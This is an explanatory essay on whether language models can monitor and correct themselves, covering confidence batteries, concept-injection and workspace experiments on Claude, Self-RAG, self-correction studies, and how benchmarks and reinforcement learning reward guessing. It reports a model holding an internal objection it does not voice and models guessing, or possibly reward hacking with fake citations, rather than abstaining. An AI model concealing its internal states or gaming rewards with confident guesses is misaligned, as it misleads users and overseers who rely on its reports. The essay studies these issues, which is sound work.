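A model that withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores +50 points. Cacioli tested 20 models that were current in early 2026. The table gives a selection, with accuracy ranks that leave out one outlier:

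| Model | Accuracy rank | Mean withdraw delta |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | +14.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | +27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | +39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | +31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | +5.1 |

Cacioli sorts models into three profiles. Five models, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1, the outlier, withdrew 91–99% of its answers, even though it got every question right in four of the areas. Eight models withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones. These profiles are fragile, since moving the cut-offs by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models.

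The battery's headline finding is that accuracy and self-monitoring rank models in roughly opposite orders. However, Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and mean withdraw delta, a measure of self-monitoring, and calls the two approximately independent, which is a better description. This independence still matters to anyone choosing a model, because high accuracy doesn't imply that the model can flag its mistakes.

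Many of the questions were too easy to measure monitoring well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98% of the 88 number questions right and only two wrong. Its delta of +93.0 on these questions matches withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the 86 right ones. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, the delta would have been about +43. Without the number questions, its average delta falls from +39.4 to +26.0.

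In the sixth area, the model chooses whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline. A right answer earns full credit, asking for a hint caps the credit at half, and declining earns a quarter. Sonnet answered 71 of the 72 questions directly and scored 91%. Cacioli takes its reliance on direct answers as a sign that it monitors its answers without regulating its behaviour. But a hint raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right without it is below one half, so even perfect use of hints would have added about four points, and answering nearly everything was close to the best strategy.

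On the hardest questions, six trick questions about invented words, 17 of the 20 models got every one wrong but still kept and bet on every answer. A model can make these mistakes with full confidence, as with the medical errors in Yax and colleagues' experiment.

### Separating monitoring from ability

The withdraw delta partly depends on how willing a model is to withdraw anything. Psychologists have a measure, meta-d′, that corrects for this and for how good someone is at the task. It builds on d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of ability from signal detection theory. If a model judges statements true or false, then

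d′ = z(share of true statements it calls true) − z(share of false statements it calls true)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that calls 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones true has a d′ of about 2.

Meta-d′ is calculated from the confidence ratings instead. It is the d′ an ideal judge would need for its confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as the model's does. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A value of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower value means some of that evidence is lost. A value above 1 means the ratings also reflect information that never went into the answers.

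Calibration depends on a model's overall level of confidence as well as its monitoring, so a model can score worse just because it is overconfident. AUROC is unaffected by the overall level but still depends on ability. Under the usual assumptions of normally distributed evidence and no bias towards "true" or "false", an ideal judge with a d′ of 1 gets 69% of answers right, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. With a d′ of 2, it gets 84% right and has an AUROC of 0.80. Monitoring is perfect in both cases, so the M-ratio is 1. A model with a d′ of 2 but an AUROC of only 0.66 would have an M-ratio of 0.5.

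The survey by Liu and colleagues reports M-ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 when researchers take confidence from token probabilities, and 0.62 to 0.92 when models state it. The figures come from different studies and models, but they suggest that some information is lost when models put their confidence into words. The rating scale causes part of the loss. When asked for confidence from 0 to 100, models gave one of three values over 75% of the time, and a scale from 0 to 20 improved their M-ratios.

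An earlier study by Cacioli found that AUROC and M-ratio ranked models in opposite orders, but it tested only four models, so a complete reversal would occur by chance 1 time in 24. The survey also reports Cacioli's advice to prefer models with a high M-ratio wherever a system relies on confidence. This advice is doubtful when confidence is used to filter out errors. A model with a d′ of 2 and an M-ratio of 0.8 has a meta-d′ of 1.6, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than that of a model with a d′ of 1 and a perfect M-ratio of 1, whose meta-d′ is only 1.

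Meta-d′ also can't show whether a model reads its own state or only imitates doing so. A model that lowers its confidence on rare names would raise its meta-d′ without reading its own state. To show that a state causes a report, an experimenter has to change the state and check whether the report changes.

### Planting a thought

Concept injection does this directly. Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models notice concepts that experimenters insert into their activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper, describe a variant of the test:

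1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about lightning", and subtract the average over 100 other concepts. The result is a vector for lightning.
2. Tell the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations, and ask what it detects.
3. Add the vector to the activations while the model reads this message.
4. See whether the model names lightning.

A full test also needs trials with nothing injected. The detection rate is the share of injected trials in which the model reports the injected thought, and the false-alarm rate is the share of trials without an injection in which it reports one. A detection rate of 40% would be no evidence of detection if the false-alarm rate were also 40%. In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude from Lindsey's work and a related study that models can detect injected concepts in some settings, but the ability is fragile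 and seems to depend on post-training.

Gurnee and colleagues also began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. Because every reply then claims a detection, this version tests which concept the model names but can't give a false-alarm rate. With nothing injected, the most likely answer was "elephant". A reading of the model's activations showed "elephant" already present while the model was processing the question, which suggests the answer wasn't simply confabulated. When the experimenters injected a different concept at that stage, such as "lightning", the model named it in most trials. It did so only at the point where the report was due, not earlier in the reply.

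### A workspace for reportable concepts

The reading came from a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the activations h_ℓ at one token changes the final-layer activations at that token and later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging is meant to find concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts. About 25 of these word directions are active at any moment. The paper calls the part of an activation built from a few of them the activation's J-space component.

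In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and then named it. The lens showed "Soccer" before the model answered. When the experimenters replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, its answer changed to rugby. The method partly guarantees this result, because the lens finds directions by their effect on output.

A stronger test used concept vectors that don't depend on the lens, the ones from "Tell me about…". Gurnee and colleagues split each vector into its J-space component, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, and swapped each part at the same strength. Swapping the J-space component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. That 5% fell to zero when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

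The same directions affect reasoning that the model never writes out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer to 6. Across 50 similar problems, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. So a model's report can draw on a concept that the model also uses in its reasoning.

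This channel omits much of what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for Spanish with the one for French. The model then said the language was French, which matched the altered direction. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, using information elsewhere in the network. A model can therefore report one part of its state accurately and still be wrong about what drives its output.

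The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace", a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once, but takes no position on subjective experience. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the lens detects only concepts that have a single-token name. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several exchanges with Lindsey. The Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

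Some of the paper's results look like self-monitoring. The experimenters told Sonnet not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%, up from 17% and 30% before post-training. Neither appeared when Sonnet was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues call this a trace of metacognition, but only tentatively, because the instruction itself might trigger the words, whether or not Sonnet fails to suppress the concept. Blocking the concept from the J-space and checking whether "damn" disappears would help to show whether the words depend on that failure.

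In another experiment, the researchers started the model's reply with its less preferred option, for example in a choice between animal welfare and cheap food. "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. If "BUT" marks an objection, the model had an internal state that it didn't report.

The paper also reports a result that favours imitation. Suppressing the most active J-space directions made the model's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness flat and mechanical, and did the same to its descriptions of an imagined person opening a letter. The model may therefore use the same directions to write vivid accounts of its inner life as it does to write fiction.

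### Torn between two years

The survey by Liu and colleagues judges that models are not yet capable of robust metacognition, but individual findings are mixed. Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5 could explain how it weighed different factors in a decision about as well as people can, while GPT-4o couldn't. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't keep track of how long its own reasoning was, but smaller models trained on R1's reasoning had reliable internal estimates of how far through their reasoning they were. A network can apparently hold this information without reporting it accurately, although this comparison involves different models.

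Most studies in the survey associate larger models with better metacognition, but the pattern varies by model family. On one section of Cacioli's battery, the withdraw delta rose with size in the GPT-5.4 family, from +17.1 to +27.7, but fell from +30.1 to +11.2 across three Qwen models and stayed flat for Gemma. Longer reasoning may not improve metacognition. Sha and colleagues found that it made models more accurate but worse at judging their answers, at least on tasks with digits. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement between studies to differences in prompts, tasks and ways of measuring confidence. The tests also measure different abilities, so a model could pass concept injection and fail a confidence game.

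For one of the survey's positive findings, Li and colleagues gave models scored examples of their own activations and had them report or control those activations. Models of about 8 to 70 billion parameters often did better than chance, but only for a small part of the activation space. This fits well with the workspace result, in which Gurnee and colleagues found that reports depend on a small share of what the network represents.

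Claude models therefore meet the third sense of awareness for some concepts. When experimenters changed a concept inside the model, its report changed too, and a habit of saying plausible things can't explain that. The evidence that models can report their own uncertainty is weaker, though this ability matters more for catching errors. To test a report such as "I was torn between 1887 and 1893", an experimenter would change how evenly the network was split between the two years, keep the question the same, and see whether the report changed to match.

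A model asked to report its uncertainty may have little internal uncertainty to report. When Gurnee and colleagues fed Sonnet an artificial blend of two country names, the early layers represented the blend in proportion, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activations settled close to one country or the other. Uncertainty about a remembered date may behave differently from an ambiguous input. If it behaves the same way, the model could settle internally on a wrong date, such as 1887, and still report accurately that it had settled on 1887.

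## Does checking and revising its own draft improve a model's output?

A model that registers doubt about the Tarnbury footbridge still has to do something with it. It can search for the county record, compare its draft with what it finds, or reread the draft and write another. Any of these steps can spoil a right answer as well as repair a wrong one. Let a be the share of drafts that are right, h the share of right drafts that the extra step spoils, and f the share of wrong drafts that it repairs. Accuracy afterwards is

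a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

so the step helps only if (1 − a)f > ah. A model that is right 75% of the time has to repair wrong drafts at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95%, the ratio is 19. Whether a model can manage that seems to depend mostly on whether the check brings in information that the draft lacked.

### How Self-RAG grades its own sentences

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, built such checks into the model's vocabulary. They added "reflection tokens", which the model writes between its sentences as grades:

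| Token type | Question it answers | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Would a search help at this point? | yes, no, continue |
| Relevance | Does this passage help with the user's request? | relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | Does the passage bear out the checkable statements in this sentence? | fully, partially, not at all |
| Usefulness | Is this a useful response to the request? | 1 to 5 |

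The training had three steps:

1. Label a sample. GPT-4 graded between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each type of token.
2. Train a critic. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 learned to reproduce GPT-4's grades, and agreed with them more than 90% of the time for most types.
3. Train the generator. The critic went through 150,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Where it judged that a search would help, a retriever inserted passages and the critic graded them. A second Llama 2 then learned to predict the annotated answers, grades included, with the passages themselves left out of the loss.

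After that the critic is no longer needed, because the generator writes the grades itself. It predicts them like any other token, in effect guessing what grade GPT-4 would have given. The outside evidence comes from the passage in the generator's context.

At each sentence, the program works out how likely "yes" is among the three retrieval tokens. If the probability is above a threshold, usually 0.2, it fetches passages (five by default), and the model writes one candidate sentence from each. The program scores candidate y, written from passage d, as

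score = p(y | x, d, earlier text) + w_rel s_rel + w_sup s_sup + w_use s_use

where each s is the probability of the best grade divided by the total for all grades of that type. The default weights w are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. The program carries the two best continuations forward and finally returns the best complete sequence.

Suppose the county record leads to "It opened in 1893", with a text probability of 0.50 and grades of 0.95 for relevance, 0.90 for support and 0.80 for usefulness, which counts half. Its score is 0.50 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 2.75. The tourist leaflet leads to "It opened in 1887", which has a higher text probability of 0.60. But the leaflet only describes the Jubilee, so relevance is 0.70 and support is 0.20. With the same usefulness grade, the total is 1.90, and the program keeps 1893. If the leaflet stated outright that the bridge opened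 in 1887, relevance and support might both be 0.95, and the wrong year would win with 2.90, because the support grade measures only whether the answer agrees with the passage.

### What the grades added

A useful control in the experiments is a Llama 2 that Asai and colleagues trained on the same instructions and answers, without grades or passages, and then gave retrieved documents at test time. All figures are percentages:

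| Model, with retrieval | PopQA (obscure subjects) | PubHealth (checking health claims) | ARC (science exams) | ASQA (long answers): expected answers included | ASQA: citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, same training pairs | 48.7 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 31.0 | 5.0 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 31.7 | 70.3 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 50.8 | 54.7 | 75.3 | 40.7 | 65.1 |

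Self-RAG's citations were far better than the control's, but its long answers contained no more of the expected content. Much of the citation gap comes from Self-RAG's design. It is trained to write each sentence from one passage, so it always has a source to attach, whereas the control was not trained this way.

ChatGPT scored 70.1% on PubHealth without retrieval and 54.7% with it, evidently because the added documents led it to wrong answers. This drop is a reason for a system to grade the passages it retrieves.

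Asai and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using versions trained on 50,000 examples. One ablation isolated a single part of self-checking by dropping only the support grade from the ranking while keeping the model and passages the same, and results on ASQA got worse. Two other changes caused large drops but are harder to interpret. Using only the top passage removes both the extra candidates and the ability to choose between them, and the version trained without a critic was also given only one passage per example. Ordinary RAG with five drafts and a simple vote would have been a fairer comparison.

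Users can adjust the weights without retraining. Raising the weight on support improved citation precision but made the text less fluent, because longer, more fluent answers tend to include claims that no passage supports.

Self-RAG is now three years old, and its base models are older. Two later systems make some of the same judgments without its reflection tokens. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to decide whether to search. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary chat model to grade relevance and support in separate steps, and cites Self-RAG for the critic that checks the system's first draft.

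### Revising with nothing new to go on

Self-RAG compares a sentence with a document. Many other proposals simply have the model review its work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this intrinsic self-correction and tested it with three prompts: answer the question, review the answer for problems, then answer again in light of the review. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K (school mathematics) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice common sense):

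| Model | Test | First answer | One round | Two rounds | Stopping when the answer key says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

The last column shows why earlier papers had reported success. Their experiments stopped the loop once an answer matched the key, which sets h to zero, so accuracy could not fall. Even random guessing would raise accuracy under that rule. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so guessing at random among the options not yet ruled out would correct half the errors in two tries. That would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, compared with the 89.7% it actually reached.

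Without the answer key, the models changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. GPT-4's correct answers on 200 GSM8K questions fell from 191 to 178, so it abandoned at least 13 that had been right. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked the cost of eating two yogurts a day for 30 days at four for $5. It correctly answered $75, but when told to find problems with the answer, it wrongly reported a mistake in its calculation.

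Some of the damage came from that kind of wording, which assumes the answer has a fault. GPT-4 Turbo started at 91.5% on GSM8K. When the prompt asked it to verify whether the answer was correct and explain, it scored 91.0% after both rounds, a difference of one question in 200. A neutral review therefore had little effect on the stronger models of 2023, but Llama 2 got worse under every wording.

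Huang and colleagues found that self-correction can also look better than it is when it uses extra computation or when the first prompt is vague. Debate between copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0% using nine responses per question, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. In an experiment by Madaan and colleagues (2023), models had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the instructions did not clearly say that every word was required. When Huang and colleagues repeated it with GPT-3.5 and the original prompts, review raised coverage of the given words from 53.0% to 61.1%, apparently because the feedback prompt mentioned the missing words. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before review and 75.1% after.

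Huang and colleagues did not test feedback from outside tools, but they cite work in which it helped. Chen and colleagues (2023) improved models' code by showing the models the results of running it, and Gou and colleagues (2023) found that models corrected their answers better with search engines and calculators. Such tools give the model information about its draft that it lacked when writing, as Lean does when it rejects a proof.

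### When judging is easier than producing

Unaided review depends on a model's ability to recognise a right answer it failed to produce. People can often do this. For example, checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633 is easier than finding those factors. West and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* that generative models, by contrast, may be better at producing expert-like output than at understanding it. They tested understanding by having models choose the right output from several candidates and answer questions about output they had generated. Models could match or beat people at producing output but did worse than people on these tests. Because the study compared models with people, it doesn't establish that a given model is worse at judging output than at producing it.

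Whether judging is easier than generating probably depends on what the judgement requires. A small critic could learn to grade how well a passage supported a sentence because it was given both. Huang and colleagues note that models can identify inappropriate responses but have difficulty finding errors in their own reasoning. Remembered facts are the hardest to check because, without a document, a model checking a date such as "1887" has to use the same weights that produced it.

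Arithmetic lies somewhere in between, because there is often a second route to the answer. A method called Self-Verification (Weng and colleagues, 2022) works backwards. In the yogurt problem, the program writes the answer into the question as a fact ("he spends $75"), hides one of the original numbers, such as the two yogurts a day, and has the model recover it. The program then picks the candidate answer that most often lets the model recover the hidden numbers. The model is unlikely to repeat a multiplication slip when working backwards, but it may well misread the question the same way again.

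*Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) reviews several later tests. Song and colleagues (2024) describe a "generation–verification gap" that scales with pre-training compute. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that small models corrected their reasoning much better with a strong verifier than when verifying their own work. Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that self-critique lowered performance on reasoning and planning tasks, partly because models rejected correct solutions, and that performance improved only with a sound external verifier. The amount of detail in the verifier's feedback made no difference. Repeated attempts and a reliable yes or no were enough, as one would expect if the main problem is a high h.

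### Training models to correct themselves

Huang and colleagues tested prompts on models from 2023. Since then, developers have trained many models to reason at length before answering, rewarding them when software finds the final answer correct. A model that catches a mistake partway through can still earn the reward, so training can encourage checking even without a prompt to review. ReVISE (Lee and colleagues, 2025), which Oh also cites, targets this skill directly by training a model in stages to verify and refine its own answer.

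Reasoning models still have trouble recovering from a bad start. Oh, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that performance dropped by nearly 20% when a model began with a poor line of reasoning, and that later checking recovered little of the loss. Results are worse for factual questions. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which extended reasoning increased hallucinations and made models less willing to abstain, although other work finds that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately. A longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to notice a bad calculation, but it can't supply a date that the weights don't contain, and it may justify a wrong one.

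Researchers still disagree about whether models can correct themselves without outside feedback. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) claims in its title that they can, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) treats their failure to do so as a "blind spot" to be addressed. The evidence for training with outside feedback is firmer, and includes the small model that improved greatly after learning to repair Lean proofs from error messages. For a current chatbot working alone, the useful figures would be h and f on its own first drafts, measured without an answer key to decide when it stops revising.

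### Deciding when to search

Even if outside evidence makes checking work, Yona and colleagues argue that a system should decide whether to search based on its uncertainty, rather than search every time. In their view, search frees the model from having to store every fact, but the model must then judge when its own knowledge is enough and which source to believe if a retrieved page contradicts it. They say that current search agents lack awareness of their own uncertainty and search too often, and they support this claim with four papers, including the one by Lin and colleagues.

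Lin and colleagues measured needless searching in Search-R1, an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent searched on every question in seven question sets, although the model could have answered 27.6% of the questions from memory. Its training reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not penalize needless searches.

The obvious fix is to reward right answers but subtract a little, such as 0.05, for each search. The trouble is that a model can collect this bonus by searching less everywhere, including where it needs to. Lin and colleagues instead separated answering from deciding:

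1. Train the model to answer each question in two ways, from memory alone and with a search engine.
2. Have it answer each training question several times from memory. If at least half the answers are right, the correct decision is "no search needed".
3. Train it to reason briefly about whether it knows the answer and then decide, with a reward for the correct decision.

They compared the approaches on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

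| Training | Questions answered correctly | Answerable from memory, of questions it chose not to search | Search skipped, of questions answerable from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | rarely skipped a search | about 0% |
| Small penalty per search | 33.2% | 36.1% | 76.8% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% | 68.8% |

AdaSearch made roughly a third fewer searches than Search-R1 and lost about two points of accuracy. The middle column shows that when the model judged that it could answer without searching, it was wrong more often than not. The figure for a Llama model of the same size was 53.0%. Accuracy fell only slightly because a search would also have failed on many of those questions.

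These measurements support a narrower claim than the one Yona and colleagues make. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and it could search only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues' measure of decision quality gives a score of zero to an agent that always searches, even when it is the most accurate agent tested. A search that returns only information the model already had can still give the reader a source.

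A better rule compares answering from memory with searching first. Let p be the chance of a right answer from memory, q the chance after a search, and c the downside of searching, such as delay, as a share of the value of a right answer. Searching is worthwhile if q − p > c. For a question about a drug dose, c is tiny, so the system should nearly always search. For a casual question that the model gets right 95% of the time, searching may not be worth the wait. The subject also matters. When Asai and colleagues raised Self-RAG's threshold so that it searched less, accuracy fell more on PopQA's obscure subjects than on health claims.

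The greatest weakness of uncertainty-governed search is that the rule also needs an accurate p. A model that gives 1887 a probability of 0.97 will not look up the footbridge, so such a system never checks the consistent errors that confidence scores miss. An agent that always searches might still find the county record. Yona and colleagues want tests of agents to penalise both needless searches and misplaced trust in a source, even when the final answer is right.

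### Two pipelines that combine the steps

Oh's monitor–generate–verify system follows a theory of human metacognition by the psychologist John Flavell. It adds an assessment before the draft as well as a check after it, using Llama 3.1 8B and no outside evidence:

1. Monitor. The model lists the mathematics a problem needs and rates its difficulty d from 0 to 1, without solving it.
2. Generate. It picks one of about 20 strategies, such as "percentage calculation", and writes a solution. The program allows 400 + 400d tokens and sets the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.3 + 0.2d.
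3. Verify. The model scores the solution from 0 to 1 for coherence, plausibility, consistency and whether it answers the question. If the mean is at least 0.85, the program stops. Otherwise the scores go back to the monitor for another cycle, up to three in all, and the program returns the solution with the highest mean.

The new system correctly answered 75.4% of 659 GSM8K problems, compared with 67.1% for Self-Verification and 68.4% for Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its draft. The new system took 9.6 seconds per problem, while Self-Verification took 7.5 and Self-Refine took 7.0. Its lead of 46 problems over Self-Refine is probably too large to be sampling noise, though Oh ran the comparison only once.

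The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of self-checking. Oh didn't test a single ordinary answer, so all three methods might be worse than leaving the first draft alone, as Huang and colleagues found for other models. Oh also didn't test the system without the monitor or without the verifier. Oh reports that the system solved about 70% of the problems on its first cycle. If "solved" means answered correctly, the later cycles added only about five percentage points, and most of any advantage came from the steps before the draft. Even those steps may not be self-monitoring, since GPT-4 had compiled the list of strategies. Oh calls self-verification "fundamentally unreliable" and suggests pairing the design with a larger model or a symbolic checker.

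The pipeline by Haque and colleagues looks for outside evidence when the model seems unsure. It has four phases:

1. Llama 3.1 8B drafts an answer from memory and splits it into separate claims. If they satisfy the constraints in the question and the model's confidence in them reaches a threshold, for example 70 out of 100, the program returns the draft.
2. Otherwise it identifies the subject and searches trusted sources for that field, such as medical or legal databases. The open web is the fallback.
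3. The model grades each document and discards irrelevant ones. If nothing is left, the program moves on to the next tier of sources.
4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining documents, splits it into claims, and scores their support. If the score is too low after both tiers, the system apologises instead of answering.

A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, compared the pipeline's results with Llama's plain answers to the same questions. Of 586 valid comparisons, the pipeline won 365, tied 156 and lost 65. It won most often on questions about who held a post between two dates (83.7%) and least often on general knowledge (50.0%). Another 64 questions got no output because the search service's quota ran out.

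Those wins can't be credited to checking, because the plain model had no search engine. An 8-billion-parameter model will usually do better on obscure dates once it can look them up. To isolate the effect of the checks, Haque and colleagues would have needed to test a version with the same searches but no grading or claim scoring. Their results also don't establish that the first phase stops at the right times. It skipped retrieval for 20% of the general-knowledge questions, which they say saved time without loss of quality. But in those cases the pipeline returns the same unaided draft it is compared with, so a tie is nearly guaranteed whether the draft is right or wrong.

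They also report a "hallucination rate" of 13.6% to 33.1% on four of the five question sets. They count a claim as a hallucination if the retrieved documents don't support it, so the rate would include true statements from memory and exclude false ones copied from a retrieved page.

Checking an answer claim by claim can miss a false premise in the question. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, the pipeline found reports of his 2022 victory and wrongly confirmed that he had won a second. About 14 of its 65 losses involved a false or unanswerable premise of this kind. The documents it retrieved were on the right subject, and the support check still accepted the answer. Haque and colleagues recommend testing the question's premise before searching.

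## Do benchmarks and training reward guessing?

Haque and colleagues' pipeline returns an apology when its sources don't support an answer. A model working from memory could likewise reply "I don't know" when someone asks about the Tarnbury footbridge, but models often give a year anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to pre-training, which produces some false statements even from text that contains none, and partly to the tests developers use to compare finished models, which give no credit for answering "I don't know".

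### False statements from true text

The argument about pre-training compares writing a statement with judging one. Take a set of plausible statements, of which some are valid (V) and the rest are errors (E). Build a test in which half the items come from the training text, all of it valid, and half are random errors. Any language model can sit this test if we count it as accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Call its share of wrong verdicts err_iiv, for "is it valid". The share of false statements the same model writes then satisfies

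err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training text. It is a weak measure of miscalibration.

The proof treats accepted errors and rejected valid statements separately. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. When the model rejects valid statements, the training text has given some probability to statements below the cut-off, and a model with a small δ must give such statements about as much in total. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability there, so the rest falls on errors.

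Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. The right date makes up half the test, so rejecting it makes err_iiv 1/2. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate sr, the share of N training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

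err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. If 20% of 100 million birthday mentions are one-offs and δ is 0.01, the model gets at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0.01 = 17% wrong. With a million mentions, the guarantee drops to about 7%.

A model may well memorise a birthday it saw only once, but the number of birthdays seen once indicates how many it never saw. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about a fifth of new questions will concern people whose birthdays the text left out.

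### How far the bound reaches

These results apply only to models that closely match their training text. A model that always replies "I don't know" never errs, but it has a large δ. Post-training can move a model away from the text. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. The bound therefore explains where false statements come from, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot.

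Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make the stronger claim that hallucination is inevitable for every model. Their proof lists all possible models and constructs a set of "true" answers that differs from each model's output on at least one input. This shows that no model can be right about everything, but a model could still avoid hallucinating by answering only what it can look up or calculate and declining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues offer such a model as a counterexample.

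The bound also assumes that the training text is free of errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as whatever the training documents contain. A falsehood that many documents repeat would therefore count as true.

Invented references, a familiar kind of hallucination, fit the singleton account poorly. Authors publicise their books and articles, so most real references appear many times in the training text, yet models have often made up false ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store titles. Their theory allows for this cause, but it is separate from singletons.

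### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0. Even guessing someone's birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365. A model with search still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

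OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

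The table shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. It doesn't show that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess, because the models come from different generations and differ in much besides their willingness to abstain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes but don't separate them by experiment. There is also some evidence against a strong version of the argument, since OpenAI was able to resist the incentive when it released the newer model, which declined half the questions, while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards.

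Reinforcement learning may be a more direct cause of guessing than leaderboards. If a developer rewards a model only when software marks its final answer correct, guessing scores better on average than admitting uncertainty, as it does on the benchmarks, but the reward also changes the model's weights. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, makes this point in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*.

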